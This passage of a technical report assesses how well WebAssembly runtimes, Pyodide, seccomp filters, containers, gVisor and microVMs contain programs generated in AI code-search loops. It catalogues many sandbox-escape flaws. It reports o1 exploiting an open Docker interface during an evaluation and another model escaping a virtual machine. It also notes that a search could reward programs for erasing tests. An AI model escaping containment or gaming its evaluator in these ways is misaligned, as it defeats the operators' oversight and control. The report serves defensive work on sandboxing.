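The critical Cranelift flaw was in a part of the compiler that researchers had formally verified. Cranelift uses translation rules that each replace a pattern of operations with machine instructions. To verify a rule, researchers describe the pattern and the instructions mathematically, then use a solver to search for an input on which their results differ. If none exists, the rule is correct for every input, which testing can't establish.

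The proof, however, covered a mathematical model of the rules, which someone has to update when the rules change. Wasmtime 32 introduced the faulty rule, but nobody had updated the model to match that version. Once the team did, the verifier flagged the same bug that the AI tools had found. The Bytecode Alliance now plans to put the verifier into Wasmtime's main code repository so that it checks every rule change automatically.

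Even an up-to-date proof of the translation rules would cover only part of the compiler. Academic projects have tried to prove more. vWasm, a compiler from Carnegie Mellon University, has a machine-checked proof that the code it generates stays inside the sandbox. Its companion, rWasm, translates WebAssembly into safe Rust and relies on the Rust compiler to enforce memory safety. VeriWasm checks the finished machine code for violations, so operators have to trust the checker and its model of the processor, but not the compiler that produced the code.

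Such tools could make compiler escapes much rarer. But they can't show whether a host should have supplied a function that opens files, because a proof of memory isolation assumes that any function the host supplies is permitted.

### Further escapes in October

Six weeks after the April release, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) announced a fix for a high-severity flaw. *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the project fixed two sandbox escapes in Cranelift in October, both rated 9.9. The maintainers had not reported any attacks that used them.

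One of these flaws affected every processor type, including x86-64. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026) classifies it as numeric truncation, meaning the compiler stored a number in too few bits. In very large or specially built functions, the number overflowed without warning, and the compiler then referred to the wrong value. The mistake was in Cranelift's internal bookkeeping, which a proof about its translation rules would not cover.

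The other October flaw broke the control-flow restrictions on ARM64. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026), the compiler generated a wrong branch target for extremely large tables of jump destinations. A program could therefore jump to a location that validation had not approved.

All three versions that had fixed April's critical ARM64 flaw still contained this one, so the AI search had missed it. The truncation flaw is weaker evidence against the search, because version 43, the newest in April, was already free of it. The long-term version 36 kept the flaw until October, so an operator who stayed on that version and installed every update was still exposed for months.

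On 4 December, OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) listed another critical flaw, rated 9.8, in which the numbers Cranelift uses for jump distances could overflow. OffSeq did not describe it as a sandbox escape. The April release had raised the project's total of critical advisories from two to four, and these later flaws brought it to at least seven.

The October and December flaws all appeared at extreme sizes, which ordinary tests seldom reach. Limiting the size of candidate programs might keep them from triggering some flaws of this kind, but the updates would still be necessary.

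Who controls the module matters more. The Hacker News notes that both October escapes require Wasmtime to compile a module that the attacker controls. A search that evolves programs in Rust or C and compiles each one to WebAssembly gives every candidate that control. A search for Python programs can instead compile a single module, the Python interpreter, and pass it each candidate as data. The candidate then can't choose the instructions Cranelift translates, though a compiler flaw could still affect the interpreter's code.

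The rise in advisories shows that AI tools can find escapes in a runtime that experts had spent thousands of hours checking. It doesn't show that Wasmtime became less safe in 2026, since some of the bugs were old and the team could fix them once they were found. Wasmtime's source code is public, so a capable model in a search loop could in principle look for flaws the same way. It would lack the team's testing system and instructions to find bugs, unless the operator supplied something similar or a high score depended on an escape.

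### Side channels

A program can sometimes extract data from the host's memory without breaking any of WebAssembly's rules. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018, exploits speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before confirming that they are needed. For example, the processor may read memory before finishing a bounds check, predicting that the check will pass. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the read has already changed which data is in its cache. By timing later reads, a program may be able to infer the forbidden value.

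Wasmtime includes protections against Spectre. A host can also make it harder for a program to take the timing measurements Spectre needs by supplying no precise clock and no threads. The simplest precaution is to keep passwords and test answers out of the process that runs candidate programs, because Spectre can only leak data that the processor can reach from that process. Spectre reads data without changing it, so it could reveal test answers but not directly alter a score.

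### Host functions that give too much away

Some of Wasmtime's 2026 advisories concerned file functions in its WASI implementation that allowed more than the host had intended, though memory isolation held in each case. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) describes a check that did not treat emptying a file as writing to it, so a program with read-only permission could erase the contents. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0188* (2026) describes another way to bypass file permissions, using links and renaming. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* describes a flaw, rated 8.8, in how file paths were handled.

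In code search, a file that the operator marked read-only may well contain the tests. An evaluator that treats an empty test file as a pass would then reward a program for erasing the tests. A host that supplies no file functions avoids all three flaws. A search for mathematical functions rarely needs file access, since the evaluator can send the input and receive the output directly.

Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, receives far more from its host. Applications usually run it inside a JavaScript runtime. Emscripten, the toolkit that compiles it, generates JavaScript that imitates an operating system, including a file system held in memory. This JavaScript also contains functions that let compiled code run JavaScript in the host. Once a program can use those functions, the next barrier is any limit on what the host's JavaScript is permitted to do.

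Tokarev and Pearl found the same mistake in seven products that embedded Pyodide. Each product restricted Python modules or functions by name but overlooked a lower-level interface through which Python code could call powerful host functions. The code could sometimes also recover a blocked module through Python's object references. WebAssembly kept the program inside its linear memory, but the program escaped the sandbox through functions that the host had made available.

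The findings led to four CVEs and different responses from the projects:

| Product | Purpose | CVE and severity | What the project did |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow automation | CVE-2025-68668, 9.9 | Moved Python to external runners |
| Grist | Spreadsheets | CVE-2026-24002, 9.1 | Moved Pyodide to a JavaScript runtime with permissions |
| Terrarium | Running model-written code | CVE-2026-61522, 9.3 | Archived the project without a fix |
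| smolagents | AI agents | CVE-2026-10613, 8.3 | Removed its WebAssembly executor |
| langchain-sandbox | Running agents' code | None | Archived the project |
| stlite | Python apps in browsers and on desktops | None | Made no code change |
| cibuildwheel | Building and testing Python packages | None | Made no code change |

The JavaScript runtime largely determined how much damage an escape could do. n8n, Grist and Terrarium used Node.js, which normally gives code all the permissions of its process. In n8n, that could include passwords and access keys for every service connected to a user's workflows. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pyodide Sandbox Escape Enables Remote Code Execution in Grist-Core* reports that a single spreadsheet formula could run commands on the host in Grist, and that Grist fixed this in version 1.7.9 by making Deno the default runtime. Deno blocks access to files, the network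 and other programs unless the application grants it.

Deno's permissions limit what a program can do after it escapes Pyodide, but they don't prevent the escape. They also help only if the application grants few of them. The optional WebAssembly executor in smolagents already used Deno, but its default settings let Deno start other programs so that agents could use their tools. A program that reached Deno could then do the same. In langchain-sandbox, Tokarev and Pearl found a way to start other programs regardless of Deno's permission setting.

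n8n's move out of Pyodide illustrates the value of a second boundary. The new runners' restrictions on Python also failed, in CVE-2026-0863, but a separate container limited the damage.

Terrarium came closest to code search because Cohere, the AI company that released it, built it to run code from users and language models. It limited which JavaScript objects Python code could access. Cohere fixed a separate flaw in those limits, but the fix left the lower-level interface open. Terrarium was designed to run in a container, so code that escaped gained the permissions of the container's process, but not automatically those of the whole machine.

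The developers of stlite and cibuildwheel answered that whoever deploys the software is responsible for isolating it. Tokarev and Pearl accept this for a library that clearly documents the requirement, but not for a product that presents itself as isolated. Anyone who runs a code search loop is in the deployer's position either way, and has to find out which host functions a candidate program can reach. Tokarev and Pearl recommend removing unneeded functions from the compiled module, because blocking their names in Python leaves the functions in place. They also recommend putting the whole runtime in a separate process or container.

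### Compared with restricted Python

A small WebAssembly runtime with few host functions is a significantly stronger boundary than restrictions inside Python. A WebAssembly module starts with no outside access and can call only the host functions on a list that a reviewer can read, whereas a Python sandbox starts with an interpreter that can do almost anything and tries to remove the dangerous parts. D'Aprano's idea of auditing each permitted operation was hard to apply to Python, but it is practical for a module with three host functions.

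Most of the Python escapes used features that worked as intended, such as error reports and text formatting, whereas Wasmtime's critical escapes required the compiler to produce incorrect code. Several of the Wasmtime escapes also depended on unusual settings or very large inputs. A compiler bug has a definite fix, because WebAssembly's rules state what the code should have done. Python has no comparable rule limiting what an error report can reveal to the program that caused the error.

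New features cause problems in both WebAssembly and RestrictedPython. One critical WebAssembly flaw from April required 64-bit memories, and four moderate ones involved the component model, a recent extension for connecting modules. But a WebAssembly host can usually turn such features off, and most candidate programs would not need them. RestrictedPython's maintainers must instead review each new version of Python.

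Comparing Wasmtime with Python sandboxes by counting CVEs would be misleading. Wasmtime has had well-funded developers, continuous fuzzing and a three-week AI search, so its list of known flaws reflects how hard people have looked. Few Python sandboxes have had comparable attention, yet several broke quickly. Companies also risk more on WebAssembly. Fastly, for instance, runs its customers' code in Wasmtime on shared infrastructure.

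The advantage is still not enough for a large search with a capable model. Wasmtime had critical escapes in both April and October. A search that compiles a million strange programs also resembles a fuzzer, so it might trigger a compiler bug by accident. The bug would probably cause a crash or a wrong score, but a program whose wrong score was high would survive into the next round. An operating-system sandbox around the runtime would limit the damage from an escape, and rerunning the best programs under a different runtime would expose many of the false scores.

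Python programs can have this protection too. If the host runs a Python interpreter as a WebAssembly module and supplies only a way to pass input and output, a candidate program can follow every object reference and still reach only the interpreter's own memory. The seven Pyodide products lost this protection because of their host functions, not because they combined Python with WebAssembly. An interpreter run this way is slower than ordinary Python, and scientific libraries work only if someone has compiled them for it. Programs that need a graphics processor are harder to support, because the host must supply functions that reach the processor's driver, and WebAssembly's checks do not cover flaws in that driver.

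## How well do seccomp filters and containers protect the host?

On Linux, operators usually limit the damage from a failed language-level sandbox with a seccomp filter, a container or both. These work on programs in any language, because every program depends on system calls. But the kernel that enforces the restrictions also handles the system calls they permit, so a bug in the code for a permitted call can let the program bypass them.

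### How a seccomp filter decides

To make a system call, a program puts the call's number and up to six arguments in the processor's registers and hands control to the kernel. The kernel then runs the filter, a small program attached to the process earlier. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the number, the arguments and a few other facts, such as the processor architecture. Its verdict may be to allow the call, return an error, kill the process or refer the call to a supervising program. If a process has several filters, the kernel follows the strictest verdict. Child processes inherit the filters, so a candidate program can't escape them by starting another program.

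Filters work well when the important information is a number. To open a network connection, a program first creates a socket, which is one end of the connection, by calling `socket` with three numbers. The first is an address family, where 2 means ordinary internet addresses and 40 means a channel between a virtual machine and its host. A filter can allow family 2 and refuse family 40.

Opening a file is harder to control. The program passes the file's name as a pointer, the address in its own memory where the name begins, and the filter can read only that address. The filter can block every attempt to open a file, and it can often block just the attempts to open one for writing, because the usual call passes that request as a separate number. But it can't let the program read the input data while blocking it from reading the test answers.

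Linux forbids seccomp filters to follow pointers into a program's memory, because the program could change the data after the filter checked it. Suppose a filter could read file names and approved one thread's request to open a permitted file. If another thread changed the name before the kernel read it again, the kernel would open a file that the filter never checked. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. A supervising program can examine such data, but the kernel documentation advises it to copy the data first and base its decision on the copy.

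A filter that checks only system call numbers can also let dangerous calls through. Many 64-bit systems also accept 32-bit system calls, which are numbered differently, so a number that is harmless in one scheme may be dangerous in the other. The Linux kernel documentation calls forgetting to check the architecture the biggest pitfall in writing a filter. It also states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." A filter reduces how much kernel code a program can reach, but something else has to control which files and machines the program can reach.

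### What a container adds

A container provides much of that protection. A tool such as Docker builds each container from several Linux kernel features, chiefly namespaces, control groups and capabilities.

Namespaces determine what a process can see. SKAO's *How containers work*, a guide from the organisation building the Square Kilometre Array telescopes, describes separate namespaces for processes, networks and mounted file systems. A candidate program in its own process namespace can't see the evaluator's process, so it can't stop it. In its own mount namespace, it can find the test answers only if the operator has put them there. Seccomp lacks this control over individual files. In a network namespace with no outside connection, the program can't send data out directly over the network.

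Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and other resources a set of processes can use. The kernel applies these limits even during a long calculation in C, where pysandbox's timeout failed. A limit on processor time slows a program but doesn't end it, so the evaluator still needs its own deadline.

Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into about 40 capabilities, and Docker grants containers 14 of them by default. With only those 14, a program running as root inside a container can change the owner of a file there but cannot load code into the kernel or set the clock.

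Root inside a default Docker container is the same user as root on the host, and only the container's other restrictions limit what it can do. A user namespace can map the container's root to an ordinary user on the host, so a program that escapes has few permissions. Docker supports user namespaces but leaves them off by default.

All of these features divide up a single kernel. Dark Reading's *Containers in the Cloud Are Great, but Are They Secure?* notes that a server with 20 Linux virtual machines runs 21 copies of Linux, while a server with 20 containers runs one. Containers therefore use fewer resources, but a flaw in that one copy can affect all 20. Containers also share some kernel resources that have no namespace, including the system's date and time, the kernel's store of cryptographic keys and the page cache, which holds copies of recently read files in memory.

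### What Docker's default filter blocks

Docker adds a seccomp filter to every container unless the user turns it off. Docker's documentation says that the filter disables "around 44" system calls out of more than 300, so roughly 250 remain available. The figure of 44 dates from at least 2016, when it appeared in the documentation for version 1.12. The current page also lists 55 significant calls that the filter blocks, though it blocks some of them only for certain arguments, and Docker has since unblocked one.

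Docker's default seccomp filter is an allowlist of system calls, but the list is long because it has to suit almost every program people might run in a container. Docker describes the filter as "moderately protective".

The filter blocks some calls because they would change things that all containers share, such as the clock. Others load code into the kernel, trace other processes or switch off a container's resource limits. Several are obsolete, and one caused an early container escape. According to the table, 34 of the 55 also require a capability, so for most of them the filter backs up a restriction that normally blocks the call already. The filter matters more for calls that any program could otherwise make.

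Docker recommends leaving its default filter unchanged. This is good advice against loosening the filter, but a search that always runs the same kind of program could tighten it. A short mathematical function that receives its input through an open channel and returns a number needs far fewer than 250 system calls, although the interpreter and numerical libraries around it need more than the function itself.

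Many containers don't have even the default filter. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines, applies no filter unless someone configures one, according to its documentation for version 1.34. Amazon's reinforcement learning containers, which Yan and colleagues described, had no seccomp profile either.

### Requests that bypass the filter

A seccomp filter restricts what a program does by checking its system calls. Linux added an interface called io_uring in 2019 that speeds programs up by letting them request operations without a separate system call for each one. The program writes its requests into a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out. One system call can submit many requests, and in one mode the kernel monitors the queue, so the program doesn't need a call to submit them. A request can open a file or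 create a socket. The filter can check the submitting call, if there is one, but not the requests in the queue, so a filter that forbids the `socket` call doesn't stop a program from creating a socket through io_uring.

Google restricted io_uring in 2023 for a different reason, the number of flaws in it. It had been paying researchers up to $133,337 for each successful attack on the Linux kernel. Koczka (2023) reported in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* that 60% of the past year's submissions had exploited io_uring, and that Google had paid about $1 million for them. Every submission that got past Google's experimental kernel defences had also used io_uring.

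The 60% partly reflects where researchers chose to look, since a new and complicated component attracts people paid to find flaws. The record against the experimental defences is harder to explain this way, because every successful researcher used io_uring despite having strong reasons to find another route. Google (2023) concluded on its security blog that io_uring was safe "only for use by trusted components". It disabled the interface in ChromeOS and on its production servers, and blocked Android apps from reaching it with a seccomp filter. Google was still investigating whether to disable io_uring by default in GKE Autopilot, its managed Kubernetes service.

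Docker's default filter now blocks all three io_uring system calls, so a program can't start using the interface. Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, accepted in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (2026) that Docker could do little else with seccomp. He then wrote a more selective filter. It runs after the kernel has copied a request's details into its own memory, where the program can't change them, so it can safely check some details that seccomp would see only as a pointer. As Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, explained, the operator can attach filters to a process, its children inherit them, and later filters can only add restrictions. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, merged the change on 10 February 2026, in time for Linux 7.0, according to the *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.h*.

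The new filters solve the visibility problem, but a permitted request can still trigger a bug in io_uring's own code, which was Google's concern. Most candidate programs gain little from io_uring, which mainly speeds up heavy file and network traffic, so a code search loses almost nothing by continuing to block it completely.

### Escapes through misconfiguration

The simplest container escapes need no software flaw, because the operator gave the container too much access. Docker's privileged mode gives a container every capability and removes the seccomp filter. A writable link to a host directory lets the program change the host's files directly. Access to Docker's control interface is just as serious, because it lets the program start a new container with any permissions.

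OpenAI documented an escape of this last kind in 2024, while testing its o1 model on a hacking exercise. Marchand and colleagues recount that the model scanned the network, found Docker's control interface open on the evaluation host, and used it to start containers and read protected files. The exposure was limited to that host. A default seccomp filter would not have helped, because the model needed only ordinary network connections, which the filter allows. Closing the interface or cutting off the network would have stopped the escape.

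Misconfiguration is also the class of weakness that AI agents exploit best in tests, and it tends to appear where people build search loops. Marchand and colleagues mention developer tools, improvised evaluation systems and fast-moving agent prototypes. For example, someone who wants an agent to build and run containers may give it access to Docker's control interface because that is the quickest way.

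### Flaws in the container runtime

A container runtime sets up the namespaces, control groups and filter, then starts the process inside them. Docker and Kubernetes normally use runc, which usually runs as root on the host and has to handle files that the container can influence, sometimes before all the restrictions are in place. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, an add-on that gives containers access to the company's graphics processors, is in a similar position, and part of it also runs as root on the host.

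| Flaw | What failed | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| runc, February 2019 (CVE-2019-5736) | A program in a container could overwrite the runc program on the host | Hosts that started or entered a hostile container running as root without a user namespace |
| runc, January 2024 (CVE-2024-21626) | runc left a host directory open when it started a process in the container | Hosts that ran a hostile image, or started another process in a hostile container |
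| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, July 2025 (CVE-2025-23266) | A helper running as root on the host accepted environment settings from the container's image | Hosts with graphics processors that ran a hostile image |
| runc, November 2025 (CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881) | runc did not fully check that the files it mounted or wrote to were the ones it intended | Hosts that let untrusted people supply images, build files or mount settings |

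Docker's default seccomp filter would not have stopped any of these escapes. The filter applies to processes inside the container, but the mistakes were in programs that run outside the container or prepare it. Inside the container, the attacks used only ordinary file operations, which nearly every program needs.

A user namespace would have blocked the 2019 flaw and made the November 2025 flaws much less dangerous, because the container's root user would not have had root permissions on the host's files. The NVIDIA flaw is harder to contain from inside the container, because the helper was running with full permissions on the host when it accepted settings from the image.

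In February 2025 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in its toolkit that its September 2024 update was meant to close. The toolkit checked a file and then used it later, when the file could have changed. Seccomp's designers avoided the same kind of race by not letting filters read the program's memory.

In most code searches the operator chooses the container image before the search begins, so a candidate program can't exploit a flaw that depends on a hostile image. That protection disappears if an agent can write build files, or if each task uses a different image from an unchecked public collection.

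The 2019 flaw is closer to the situation in code search. It required hostile code already running in the container, followed by a routine action from the host, such as starting another process there. Agent systems do this all the time. Marchand and colleagues' test system, for example, used Docker to pass each of the model's shell commands into the running container, so a long session could enter the same container hundreds of times. runc's developers fixed the flaw years ago, but hostile code would have just as many chances to exploit any later mistake in the same step.

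### Flaws in the kernel

A program that takes control of the kernel can ignore namespaces, capabilities and filters, because the kernel enforces them. A default seccomp filter would help only if it blocks the system call that exposes the kernel flaw.

CVE-2022-0492, disclosed in early 2022, was a Linux kernel flaw that allowed escapes from some containers. The kernel failed to check that a process changing a sensitive control-group setting had the necessary capability. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Docker's default seccomp filter did block the attack, as did AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux systems that enforce rules on what programs may do. Containers running with none of these protections were exposed, and they were common because Kubernetes applied no seccomp filter by default.

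The default filter did not protect against CVE-2026-31431, known as Copy Fail, which researchers disclosed on 29 April 2026. Docker (2026) describes it as a flaw in the part of the kernel that performs cryptography for ordinary programs. It let a program alter the page cache's copy of any file it could read, even without write permission. Unpatched kernels going back to 2017 were vulnerable. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* lists Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE among the systems on which the researchers confirmed the flaw.

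Many kernel attacks depend on precise timing or on details of one kernel version, so they often fail or crash the machine. Copy Fail was a logic error that attackers could exploit without relying on either, according to *Copy Fail*, a page by its discoverers, Xint Code. The attack also needed no capabilities beyond those of a default container. A program only had to create a socket that gives access to the kernel's cryptography, which Docker's default filter allowed.

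All containers share the page cache, so altering a file in one container could change what the host and other containers read if they used the same file, including a file in an image that several containers started from. A code search typically starts all its containers from one image. If that image includes the tests, one candidate program could change the tests used on the others.

Docker's attempts to block the flaw show the limits of seccomp. Docker Engine 29.4.2 made the filter refuse the cryptographic socket family, which is simple for the `socket` call because it passes the family as a number. But an older Linux call, `socketcall`, can also create sockets, and it passes a pointer to a block of memory containing the family, which the filter can't read. Docker therefore blocked `socketcall` completely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including some games and programs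 written in Go.

Version 29.4.3 allowed the older call again and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux. These systems check the request when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used, but they protect a host only if one of them is enabled. Docker kept the seccomp rule as an additional barrier and acknowledged that programs on hosts with neither system could still create the socket through the older call.

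Docker's developers had faced this difficulty years earlier. In *Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile*, a change to Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, they limited containers to five socket families. They reasoned that the others, which included the cryptographic family, were less likely to have had a proper security review. They then withdrew the rule because programs could get around it through `socketcall`, as Cormack explained in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*.

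If the rule had stayed, it would have blocked the direct route to Copy Fail before anyone knew about the flaw. A capable attacker who knew of the older call could still have got through, but a program that reached the flaw by chance, or copied a public attack unchanged, would probably have failed. Cormack suggested that users who wanted the restriction could also block all 32-bit calls. If a search runs only 64-bit programs, this disables nothing the programs need and makes the rule effective.

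### Graphics processors

Searches that tune code for graphics processors have to run candidate programs on the real hardware, so the operator has to weaken the container's isolation by making the processor's device files available inside it. Programs use these files to send requests to the driver, the software that controls the hardware.

Much of that driver runs inside the host's kernel, with the kernel's full permissions. A memory error there can be as damaging as one in Linux itself, and a namespace doesn't protect against it because the operator has given the program access to the driver.

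Seccomp can do little about the content of these requests. Programs send them mainly through `ioctl`, a general-purpose call for device-specific operations. The filter can see the operation's number, but the details usually lie behind a pointer, which the filter cannot follow. Blocking `ioctl` for the driver would make the graphics processor unusable. An operator could allow only the operations that a search needs, but would have to work out that list for each driver version and would still be trusting the driver to handle the details correctly.

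The driver is also large, and NVIDIA publishes security fixes for it several times a year. Installing one generally means stopping every job that uses the machine's graphics processors, so operators of busy training clusters have a reason to postpone it. Using a graphics processor in a container adds two pieces of privileged software to the boundary, the driver and the container toolkit. A search for mathematical functions that runs on ordinary processors needs neither.

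The risk from accidents is higher as well. A search for faster graphics code produces many programs that use the hardware in unusual ways, and some will hang it or crash the driver. Most of these failures only interrupt the search. But a crash can be a sign of memory corruption, as Ewing warned about Python in 2009, and here the corrupted memory may be the kernel's.

### What a well-configured container is worth

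A careful operator can remove many of these weaknesses by running the container as an ordinary user in a user namespace, with no capabilities, no network, a tight seccomp filter, an AppArmor or SELinux profile, and no access to the host's files except the program's input. This setup avoids the common misconfigurations and would have blocked the 2019 runc flaw and CVE-2022-0492. It would also have blocked Copy Fail if the seccomp filter blocked the socket calls. The container still starts quickly and uses little extra memory, which matters a lot in a search that runs a million programs.

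Containers are also easy to repair. Docker points out that one update to its engine protects every container on a host and requires restarting only Docker, not the whole machine. The details of Copy Fail became public before many Linux distributions had a fix, and for several days many users could address the flaw only through the engine unless they rebuilt the kernel. On 27 May, four weeks after the disclosure, Ubuntu still had no kernel patch.

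Those four weeks can also be seen as evidence against containers, because the flaw was public while the kernel beneath many containers still had it. Before it became public, the flaw had gone unpatched for about nine years. Marchand and colleagues cite surveys that list more than 200 weaknesses across the layers of software that containers depend on.

Google has written that a container "isn't a strong security boundary", as quoted by the container security company Aqua Security. According to Marchand and colleagues, the largest cloud providers typically isolate workloads with microVMs or user-space kernels, while much open-source agent software uses standard Docker for speed and compatibility.

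The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice calls for robust sandboxes in higher-risk uses and warns that agents may find configuration weaknesses or vulnerabilities in the controls around them. A default Docker container on an unpatched host had both in May 2026. Its filter allowed the dangerous socket family, and the host's kernel had the flaw that those sockets exposed.

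For short functions like those FunSearch evolved, a tightly configured container with no secrets inside it is reasonable protection for a patched host. To escape by accident, the search would have to trigger a kernel flaw through the few system calls the container still allows. But a capable agent with a shell can identify the kernel version and try every published flaw that affects it, and a default container allows it roughly 250 system calls.

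## What do user-space kernels and virtual machines add?

Containers depend on one shared kernel, and flaws in that kernel have become cheap to find. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated system that found 948 Linux flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator. The system confirmed the flaws and wrote patches for them in a single run that cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

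User-space kernels and virtual machines therefore put a separate kernel between the program and the host's.

### A kernel that runs as an ordinary process

gVisor, an open-source project that began at Google, is a user-space kernel. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary process on the host that does a kernel's job for the programs in the sandbox. gVisor's introduction for security researchers explains that the Sentry reimplements much of Linux, including memory management, file systems and networking, and never passes a program's system call through to the host. If the Sentry lacks a feature, programs in the sandbox can't use it.

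The Sentry handles some system calls without the host's kernel. When a program requests its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps. For other calls the Sentry needs the host's kernel, but it makes a system call of its own, and the program can't choose the details of that call.

Opening a file shows the difference from a container. In an ordinary container, it works like this:

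1. The program makes a system call that includes the file's name.
2. The host's kernel runs the seccomp filter, which allows the call.
3. The same kernel looks up the name among the container's files, checks permissions and opens the file.
4. It returns a file descriptor, a number that the program uses for later reads and writes.

With gVisor, the steps are different:

1. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel can carry it out.
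2. The Sentry looks up the name in its own version of the container's file system and checks permissions.
3. If the file exists only in the sandbox's memory, as a newly created temporary file might, the Sentry opens it there.
4. Otherwise, the Sentry opens the file on the host, starting from a directory that a helper process called the Gofer has made available to it.
5. The Sentry returns a descriptor to the program.

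The fourth step used to be stricter. The Gofer carried out every file operation on the host, and the Sentry's seccomp filter blocked all file system calls (gVisor, *Rootfs Overlay*, 2023). This was slow because each operation required a message to another process. The newer design, now the default, lets the Sentry open files directly, though its filter forbids following symbolic links, which are files that point to other files (gVisor, 2023). An attacker who takes over the Sentry can therefore make more kinds of requests to the host. Operators can switch back to the older design, which should barely slow a search whose programs rarely open files.

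To escape from gVisor, an attacker normally has to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host kernel that the Sentry's few permitted calls can reach. The two kernels share no code, so they are unlikely to contain the same mistake. The Sentry is also written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors common in Linux's C code.

The Copy Fail attack needed a socket connected to the host kernel's cryptographic code. Under gVisor, the request for that socket goes to the Sentry. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry itself can't create new sockets on the host unless the operator has turned on host networking.

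### A small machine with its own kernel

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, called the guest, on hardware that is partly simulated. Linux hosts usually do this with two pieces of software. KVM, part of the host's kernel, uses processor features to keep the guest within its own memory. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, simulates devices such as disks and network cards.

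QEMU, the traditional monitor, can simulate many devices. Amazon wrote a much smaller monitor, Firecracker, for its Lambda and Fargate services, which run customers' code. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) present it as a way to get a virtual machine's isolation without the usual delay and memory use. The monitor is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, and offers the guest only a few simple devices.

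When a program in a Firecracker microVM opens a file, the guest's kernel handles the whole system call. If the kernel needs data that isn't in memory, it sends a request to the simulated disk. The processor then switches from the guest to the host, and Firecracker reads the data from a file that holds the disk's contents. The host receives only a position on the disk and a length, so it doesn't have to interpret a file name that the program chose or process the guest's directories and permissions.

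An attacker who controls the guest's kernel can attack the host only through Firecracker, KVM, or any other part of the host's kernel that handles data from the guest. Firecracker runs under a seccomp filter and other restrictions, so taking it over doesn't immediately give the attacker control of the host.

A separate kernel also means a separate page cache. Copy Fail could alter files across containers because they shared one cache. E2B, a company that sells Firecracker sandboxes for AI agents, points out that each of its sandboxes has its own. E2B has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. A program that used Copy Fail in one of these sandboxes could take over its own guest, including any tests stored there, but not the neighbouring guests.

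### Escapes from virtual machines in 2026

PwnEscape is the most relevant published flaw for code search because it was demonstrated on a commercial service that runs code written by AI agents. The service belongs to Vercel, a cloud company that runs each customer's code in a separate Firecracker microVM. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found that code in a microVM could read the host's memory, about 32 bytes for each network packet it sent. Vercel confirmed this on its live service. On test machines that matched Vercel's, Yibelo also crashed the host and gained administrator control of it.

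The host's kernel acted on a position given in a packet without checking that it pointed to a permitted part of that packet. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The published details placed it in the host's ordinary networking code, outside the small device layer that makes Firecracker attractive, although Vercel's chief executive had first announced it as a flaw in KVM, as Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reported. In November, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026), a Russian news item, reported a public demonstration of a full escape from Firecracker using the same flaw.

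A microVM without a network card would have had no way to send those packets, and a search for mathematical functions rarely needs one.

Three other escapes published in 2026 were in KVM itself. A news report, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*, covers Januscape, which had gone unnoticed for 16 years. The security vendor GajShield describes Zapscape, and *When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026) discusses ITScape.

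| Flaw | Where the mistake was | What an attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) | Networking code in the host's kernel | Code running in a guest that could send network packets |
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | KVM | A guest on an Intel or AMD processor |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | KVM's memory management on Intel and AMD processors | Administrator rights in the guest, on a host that allows nested virtualization |
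| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | KVM's simulated interrupt controller on ARM64 | A guest on an ARM64 processor |

Nested virtualization lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Candidate programs almost never need it, so an operator can turn it off and remove the route Zapscape used. The need for administrator rights is a weaker obstacle to an attacker, because many agent systems already grant them inside the sandbox.

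ITScape supports the gVisor developers' argument that virtual machines are not automatically safer. Inside the host's kernel, KVM simulates an interrupt controller, which signals the processor when a device needs attention. According to gVisor's security documentation, such code can be more complex than a simple system call, and a flaw in it is just as dangerous. gVisor simulates no devices, so it avoids this class of mistake, but it has to reproduce the much larger set of Linux system calls correctly.

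AI models can find and use these flaws too. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which an engineer at that security company told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from an ordinary QEMU virtual machine. It succeeded three times:

- It first used recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel.
- After the engineer installed every available update, it used flaws that were public but had not yet reached the Linux distribution's packages, or that nobody had classified as security problems.
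- After the engineer rebuilt QEMU and the software it depends on from the latest source code, it found several zero-days.

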